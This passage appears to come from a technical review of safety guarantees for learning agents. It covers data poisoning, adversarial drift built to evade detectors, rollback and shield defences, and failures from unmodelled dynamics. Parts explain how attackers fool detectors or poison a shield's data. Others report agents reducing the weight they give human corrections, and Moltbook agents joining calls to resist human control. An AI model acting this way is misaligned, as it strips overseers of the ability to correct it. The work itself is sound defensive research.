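| A constant share | Limited | None | Error tends to zero with a redesigned penalty |

The steering example with one corrupt batch in five belongs in the first row. For some learning problems in that row, no penalty can guarantee success, because the corrupt data look exactly like a genuine change in the task. A penalty strong enough to keep out the corruption would also stop the learner from learning.

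Reducing the size of updates over time can help an attacker. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied simple classifiers that learn from a stream of 400 examples, a small share of which an attacker can alter. The attacks worked best when the learning rate fell quickly. They suggest that such a learner depends heavily on its first few examples because later updates are too small to undo their effect. On most of their datasets, attacks that used the order of the data did more damage than attacks that ignored it. Tests with randomly placed errors would therefore understate the risk.

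### Drift designed to mislead the detector

The statistical detectors described earlier assume that drift does not depend on the detector. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) points out that an attacker can study the deployed model and then change only what is needed to evade it. If attackers learn enough to make malicious inputs look exactly like legitimate ones, retraining on the same features no longer helps. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore recommend designing a classifier so that attacks remain detectable, even if that makes evasion slightly easier. In their experiments, a system built this way detected adversarial drift using correct labels for less than 6% of the data on average, while conventional methods with partial labels missed it.

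An attacker can also create false drift. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, separate attacks that corrupt individual examples from attacks that imitate an entire new pattern. Either kind can make a system adapt to a change that never happened, or slow its response to a real one. They argue that existing detectors can't distinguish real drift from injected drift, and propose a neural detector whose training limits the influence of corrupt examples. For a learning agent, an alarm should therefore not automatically trigger retraining on the latest data, because an attacker may have supplied that data.

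Detectors can still make an attack harder. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on a malware classifier paired with a drift detector that sends the most unusual files to a human analyst. An attack succeeded only if it got past both. Larger changes to the files generally fooled the classifier more often, but beyond a certain size they could lower the overall success rate because the detector became more likely to flag the files as unusual. Adding more poisoned training examples could also backfire. Both effects depended on how the detector represented the files and measured drift, so neither is guaranteed. Such a detector also gives the attacker a reason to prefer small changes.

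### Defences and their limits

Slow poisoning, like other slow drift, can only be detected against a fixed reference. In the attack that makes 52% of updates lower the gain, the average shift from the original policy after about 5,600 updates is 0.225, three times what chance would typically produce. The gain is then about 0.275, so there is still time to act. Fixed data also helped in Hu and Duan's experiments, where a learner that mixed stored clean examples into each new task resisted shifting attacks better than one that only penalised changes to its parameters. But a fixed reference is useless if the attacker corrupted the data or the policy before the operator stored it.

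A total budget works even if nobody detects the attack. If the learner may never move k more than 0.3 from 0.5, no sequence of updates can take it below 0.2. But the attacker can choose any policy within the budget, so the developer has to check the worst one. The attacker may also combine poisoning with a push on the car. The car can withstand a steady wind of 0.5 at k = 0.5, but only 0.2 at k = 0.2. Poisoning that stays within the budget can therefore make the car fail under a push that it would have survived with the original policy.

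Limiting the influence of each data source reduces what an attacker can do with a given share of the data. In the example with one corrupt batch in five, suppose the learner treats any suggested gain below 0 as 0. The corrupt batches can then lower the gain only to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. To reach 0.1, the attacker would have to corrupt four batches in five. This defence is weak if one attacker can pose as many sources. It also can't make poisoning harmless, since Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks succeeded against learners that limited the range of every example. Wang and Chaudhuri recommended averaging the classifier over many recent updates so that it never depends on only a few examples, but they did not test this.

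For agents that learn from a fixed dataset, *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates the amount of poisoning a policy can tolerate and a lower bound on its reward. An agent that keeps collecting data would need a new calculation for each dataset.

Rollback removes the effect of an attack by restoring an earlier policy. The version by Hu and Duan compares the last two updates after removing the influence of everything before them. If the result is unusually large, it discards both updates, because the comparison doesn't show which one was corrupt. For linear models, they prove that if K of T tasks are poisoned, the remaining error is at most proportional to K²/T. With ten poisoned tasks, this bound tends to zero as learning continues. If a constant share of tasks is poisoned, the bound grows, and when nearly every task is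 corrupt, rollback discards almost everything the model has learned.

In two image experiments with 10 poisoned tasks out of 100, the method flagged every attack. On one of the datasets, accuracy looked "deceptively stable" despite the attacks. But those attacks were few and large, whereas no single update stands out in the slow steering attack. Discarding the last two updates would reverse at most 0.002 of the 0.225 drop in the gain. The operator would have to go back thousands of updates, to a policy from before the attack began, and would lose all the legitimate learning since then.

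A shield limits the harm from a poisoned policy, as it does with prompt injection. But if the shield's limits come from data, an attacker can poison those data instead. In the earlier example of the method by Baheri and Wei, 120 misfires in 1,000 records gave an upper limit of 18.2%. If an attacker deleted 100 of those misfires, the estimate would fall to 2.2% and the upper limit to about 8.7%, which is too low if the true rate is 12%.

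## Environments that the model leaves out

A safety proof can fail without any attacker if the environment differs from the one in the proof. The best-known example concerns adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains while they run. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that several of these controllers were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that the same controllers could become unstable on a system almost identical to the one in the proofs.

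Their model was dy/dt = −y + 2u, where y is the output and u the control. The controller sets u to −ky plus a term for the commanded value, and learning adjusts the gain k. The model is stable for every gain above −0.5, so upward drift does no harm in it. The system they simulated also had a short lag between the control and its effect. The lag died out about fifteen times faster than the dynamics in the model, but with it the system is stable only for gains below about 17.

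The learning rule changes the gain k at a rate equal to the output times the error, which is the difference between the output and that of a target system. If a small oscillation disturbs the measured output, it appears in both the output and the error. An oscillation multiplied by itself is never negative, so on average k keeps rising. In one simulation, the command was constant, the disturbance was a sine wave of size 0.5, and the model's ideal gain was 1. The output seemed to settle, but the gain drifted upwards until the system became unstable.

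The system becomes unstable however small the disturbance is. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the system last four times as long. A limit on the rate of change would only delay the failure, and an operator watching the output would see little warning.

The stability proofs were correct, but they assumed that the designer knew how many stages of lag separate the control from the output. The real system had three stages, and the model had only one.

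### What robust adaptive control answered

Rohrs and colleagues concluded in 1983 that nobody could use these algorithms with confidence. In the version published two years later under the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) accept them where engineers can switch to a stable backup controller or provide other "safety nets". They also discuss excitation, which means varying the command enough to reveal the right gains. Slow variations can counteract the drift, but the controller may then tolerate only an extremely small mismatch. In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Åström advises against fitting a model to bad data. He suggests monitoring the excitation and, when it is too low, adding test signals or switching off learning.

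Another remedy is a hard limit on the gain, which is a total budget. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that such a limit keeps the output bounded for a class of neglected dynamics that includes the lag in the counterexample. The paper sets the limit at 16.7, just below the highest stable gain. In a simulation with an oscillating command, the gain drifted to the edge of its range in about 1,380 seconds and stayed there. Without the limit, the system became unstable.

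Choosing a gain limit of 16.7 requires some knowledge of the dynamics the model omits. Rohrs and colleagues also tested a slower, less damped lag, for which the last stable gain is only about 4.4, so that limit would be useless. A bounded error can still be unsafe. With the constants in the example, the proof allows an error more than 20 million times as large as the command.

Researchers took much longer to find useful robustness margins. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that guarantees usually stop being global once the analysis includes neglected dynamics. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad class of systems if the part that the model misses stays below a threshold. When the model is a neural network, enlarging it may shrink the missing part but can also lower the threshold,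 so a more accurate model can give a less robust controller.

### Missing state variables and unlisted hazards

Engineers often account for errors in a model's dynamics by treating them as an extra disturbance. Suppose the road pushes the steering car outwards by 5% of its distance from the middle. Inside the lane, this push adds at most 0.05 to the wind's 0.1, so the smallest safe gain rises from 0.1 to 0.15.

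A missing state variable can do more damage. Suppose each steering correction uses the position from one step earlier:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−1) + w(t).

The state now includes the previous position, but the original model omits it, and every gain from 0.1 to 1.9 is certified under that model. With a gain of k = 1.5, a car that has spent two steps at 0.1 leaves the lane thirteen steps later, even with no wind.

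For tool-using agents, Baheri and Wei bound how much risk such an omission can add. Two histories may lead to the same abstract state but give different probabilities for the next one. Let η be a limit on the sum of the absolute differences between any two such sets of probabilities. Replacing one set with another then moves at most η/2 of the probability towards harm, so over T steps the omission adds at most Tη/2 to the certified risk.

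| Steps in the task | Added risk in general | Added risk if η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5η | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 500η | 5, so the bound is useless |

To keep the added risk at 0.05 over 1,000 steps, η must be at most 0.0001. Engineers have to declare this tolerance, and they can hardly confirm one so small from logs. In the earlier example of a call with two outcomes, 1,000 records left an uncertainty of 0.123 on the same scale. Reducing that to 0.0001 would take about 1.5 billion records for each pair of state and action.

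The added term covers wrong probabilities but not missing outcomes. Suppose the engineers list two results for a call that moves a file, "moved" and "refused", but the call sometimes overwrites another file. The analysis then gives overwriting a probability of zero, and no value of η corrects this.

The specification can also omit a hazard. If it counts only destructive calls as harm, an agent can copy a password file into a public folder without affecting its certified risk. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a study of agents that modify themselves, concludes that nobody can foresee or define every form harmful change might take.

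### Checking the model while the agent runs

All these calculations need a limit on the mismatch, which the agent can estimate from its own data. Herbert and colleagues' quadcopter does this for wind, using a framework that Jaime Fisac and colleagues developed for smaller systems. When a measurement falls outside the assumed range, the quadcopter can retreat to a smaller safe set. It can do this because the value function defines nested sets, each of which is invariant if the assumed range is correct inside it.

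Suppose the steering car has k = 0.5, and the wind turns out to reach 0.25 when the car is more than 0.6 from the middle, although the limit in the model was 0.1 everywhere. The band within 0.6 is still invariant, because from its edge the car moves to at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 from the middle. Even from the edge of the lane, the car returns to this band within three steps. The retreat works only if such a band exists and the car can reach it in time.

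Data can refute a model but can't prove it correct. A single gust of 0.15 refutes a wind limit of 0.1. But if 1,000 independent gusts all stay within 0.1, the true rate of stronger gusts could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the next 1,000 gusts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one above the limit. After a million gusts within the limit, the same calculation applies to the next million.

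Even this calculation assumes that future gusts follow the same distribution as past ones. The designer can use measurements from one state to learn about another only by assuming that the two are related. The regression that Herbert and colleagues use assumes this about disturbances in nearby states. A sudden gap between buildings could violate that assumption without contradicting any measurement made outside the gap.

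The designer therefore has to supply some knowledge that the data cannot provide. Li and colleagues require a known set of models that contains the true system, and note that without such knowledge, guaranteeing hard constraints is "extremely difficult, if not impossible". If no model in the set fits the data, the operator learns that the assumption was false, but only after the agent has relied on it.

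### Environments with another learner

An initially accurate model can become wrong because another agent is learning. For example, a self-driving car merging into traffic relies on other cars to leave gaps. If their software learns that the merging car always yields, the gaps may disappear. The certificate by Baheri and Wei does not cover environments that adapt to which agent is acting.

*Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) bounds how quickly another learner, or peer, can make a useful pattern of behaviour obsolete. A pattern might be fetching a key and then opening a door. A pattern's coverage is the share of successful episodes that contain it, and the designer chooses the minimum.

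Suppose each update changes the peer's policy by a total variation of at most d in any state. In an episode with L transitions, one update changes what happens with probability at most dL, by the same argument that bounded the effect of the agent's own updates. After E updates the bound is EdL. If only a share p₀ of episodes succeed, this change can lower the coverage among them by up to EdL/p₀. A pattern whose coverage starts at a margin m above the minimum therefore survives at least

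E = m p₀ / (dL) updates, rounded down.

For a peer that learns by gradient steps of bounded size, d is proportional to the learning rate, so the guaranteed number of updates is inversely proportional to that rate. For example, suppose coverage starts at 95% with a minimum of 80%, half of all episodes succeed, L = 50 and d = 0.0001. The pattern then holds for at least 15 updates, or 30 if the peer learns half as fast. If only 5% of episodes succeed, the pattern is guaranteed to hold for only one update at the original learning rate.

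The theorem has five main premises:

- The rules of the shared environment stay fixed, and only the peer changes.
- The peer keeps the same policy throughout an episode and acts only on the current state. If it remembers earlier events, that memory has to be part of the state.
- The agent whose episodes Malenfant compares follows a fixed policy.
- Every peer update is small in every state.
- The pattern starts with some margin. If the designer requires it in 100% of successful episodes, an arbitrarily small chance of a detour is enough to break the requirement.

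If the agent is also learning, its own updates change the episodes, and the designer has to allow for them separately. The agent also cannot enforce the limit on the peer's updates, so a peer could switch to a new policy and use up the whole margin at once.

The formula gives a minimum lifetime for the pattern, which may last forever if the peer stops learning. Malenfant proves a matching maximum if the peer keeps moving in a direction that erodes the pattern. In one example, the peer can keep to a useful route or divert to another that gives 1 more reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, the theorem implies that coverage falls from 90% to below 50% after between 33 and 988 updates. Direct calculation gives about 130.

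A pattern can survive even if it no longer works well as a plan. Every successful episode may still involve fetching the key and opening the door, even though the peer has made it much harder for the agent to reach the door in time. The theorem limits how far the fixed policy's success rate can fall, from 50% to no less than 42.5% in the example above, but it gives no limit for a different policy that tries to carry out the same steps.

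Falling coverage may still be a useful warning. In a foraging game with learning partners, it predicted later failures with an average precision of 0.97, compared with 0.74 for falling reward. But these figures come from only eight pairs of agents, and Malenfant chose this measure after one specified in advance scored 0.53.

### How policy drift changes the data

Learning can also take the agent into conditions where no one has tested the model. At k = 0.5, the steering car stays within 0.2 of the middle, so its logs contain no positions farther out, however long it drives. Suppose the road slopes beyond 0.3 from the middle and pushes the car outwards by a further 0.1. If learning lowers the gain by 0.01 per update, the car can first reach the slope after update 17.

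On the slope, the wind and the road together can push the car by 0.2 per step, so the smallest safe gain is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The policy becomes unsafe at update 31, ten updates earlier than the model predicts. A model fitted to the original logs would match every record and still give the wrong limit, and collecting more data with the original policy would not reveal the slope.

Successful control can make the data less informative even in familiar states. A car that stays close to the middle of its lane makes only tiny corrections, which reveal little about how it responds to steering. Li and colleagues avoid this by adding small random actions and assuming that the disturbances push the state in every direction often enough.

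More logs tighten Baheri and Wei's bound only if they cover the state–action pairs that the agent can reach. If the agent learns to reach a new part of the environment, years of records from the old part may not help.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that if a learner edits its own learning rule, a certificate for its current policy does not cover the policies it will produce later. In their simplest example, an agent learns from task rewards and human corrections, and gradually reduces the weight on corrections. It can keep performing well while each correction has less effect. Clipping updates into a certified box would still work, but only if the agent cannot edit the clipping step.

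### The self-evolution trilemma

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that agents that learn only from one another inevitably lose some safety. According to its "self-evolution trilemma", a society of agents cannot improve itself continuously, remain completely isolated and preserve its safety all at once.

They represent safety by a distribution π*, which gives the probability that an ideally safe system would produce each possible text. They measure the loss of safety by the KL divergence of the system's distribution from π*. In each round, the system generates N texts, possibly filters them, and retrains every agent on the result alone. Isolation means that π* can affect the next version of the system only through the current one.

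Part of the argument is that an isolated system cannot gain information about π*. This is correct, but the information could stay constant, so it does not follow that safety declines. The argument also requires π* to be uncertain, because the mutual information it uses is always zero if π* is a fixed distribution.

A sample can miss rare texts. If one kind of safe text has a probability of 0.1% and N is 1,000, a sample misses it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. Wang and colleagues assume that when a sample contains neither that kind of text nor anything similar, training lowers the probability of that kind of text by a fixed fraction on average, apart from a small error term. Repeated reductions then increase the divergence from π*.

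These assumptions are too weak to prove impossibility. The theorem assumes that the system already rarely produces texts to which π* gives substantial probability. For example, π* might give refusals a probability of 5% when the system gives them 0.1%. By then the system has already lost most of the safe behaviour, and the theorem does not show that every isolated system must reach that stage. The assumption also covers only rounds in which the texts are missing, and training could restore them in other rounds. The paper's corollary concludes only that isolated systems "typically" degrade.

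An idealised case supports the concern. Suppose refusals start at 5% of texts, and each version exactly copies the frequencies in the last sample, without filtering. Chance eventually removes either the refusals or everything else, and the refusals disappear in 95% of runs. Reaching either outcome takes about 400 rounds on average with 1,000 texts per round, and about 400,000 rounds with a million. Real language models generalise between similar texts, so they may not behave this way.

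The experiments show that safety can decline much sooner. Wang and colleagues ran two self-improving systems, both based on the language model Qwen3-8B, for 20 rounds and attacked each version with 50 harmful requests. In the system that retrained its weights, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The system that stored lessons in memory became harmful more slowly but lost truthfulness faster. However, the attacks already worked well at the start, when the score was 3.6. The experiments also had no comparison system that received outside feedback, so they can't show that isolation caused the decline.

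The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one thread, agents adopted an invented religion called Crustafarianism and began writing doctrine for it. In others, they joined calls to resist human control. These are selected conversations, and the paper gives no measurements of how common such behaviour was or whether it increased.

The steering car is a counterexample to the general form of the trilemma. If software clips the gain to between 0.1 and 1.9, the car can keep learning and stay in its lane without new information about what is safe. Wang and colleagues rule out such designs by retraining every agent on the latest sample alone, which leaves no fixed record of the original standard. One of their proposed remedies does use such a record, the original model. It compares the system with that model at intervals and restores an earlier version if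 the system has drifted too far, which requires no new outside information. A stored set of tasks for an anytime-valid test of each edit would also serve as a fixed record. Such records can preserve only the standards they already contain, so an isolated system still cannot learn about a hazard that its designers missed.
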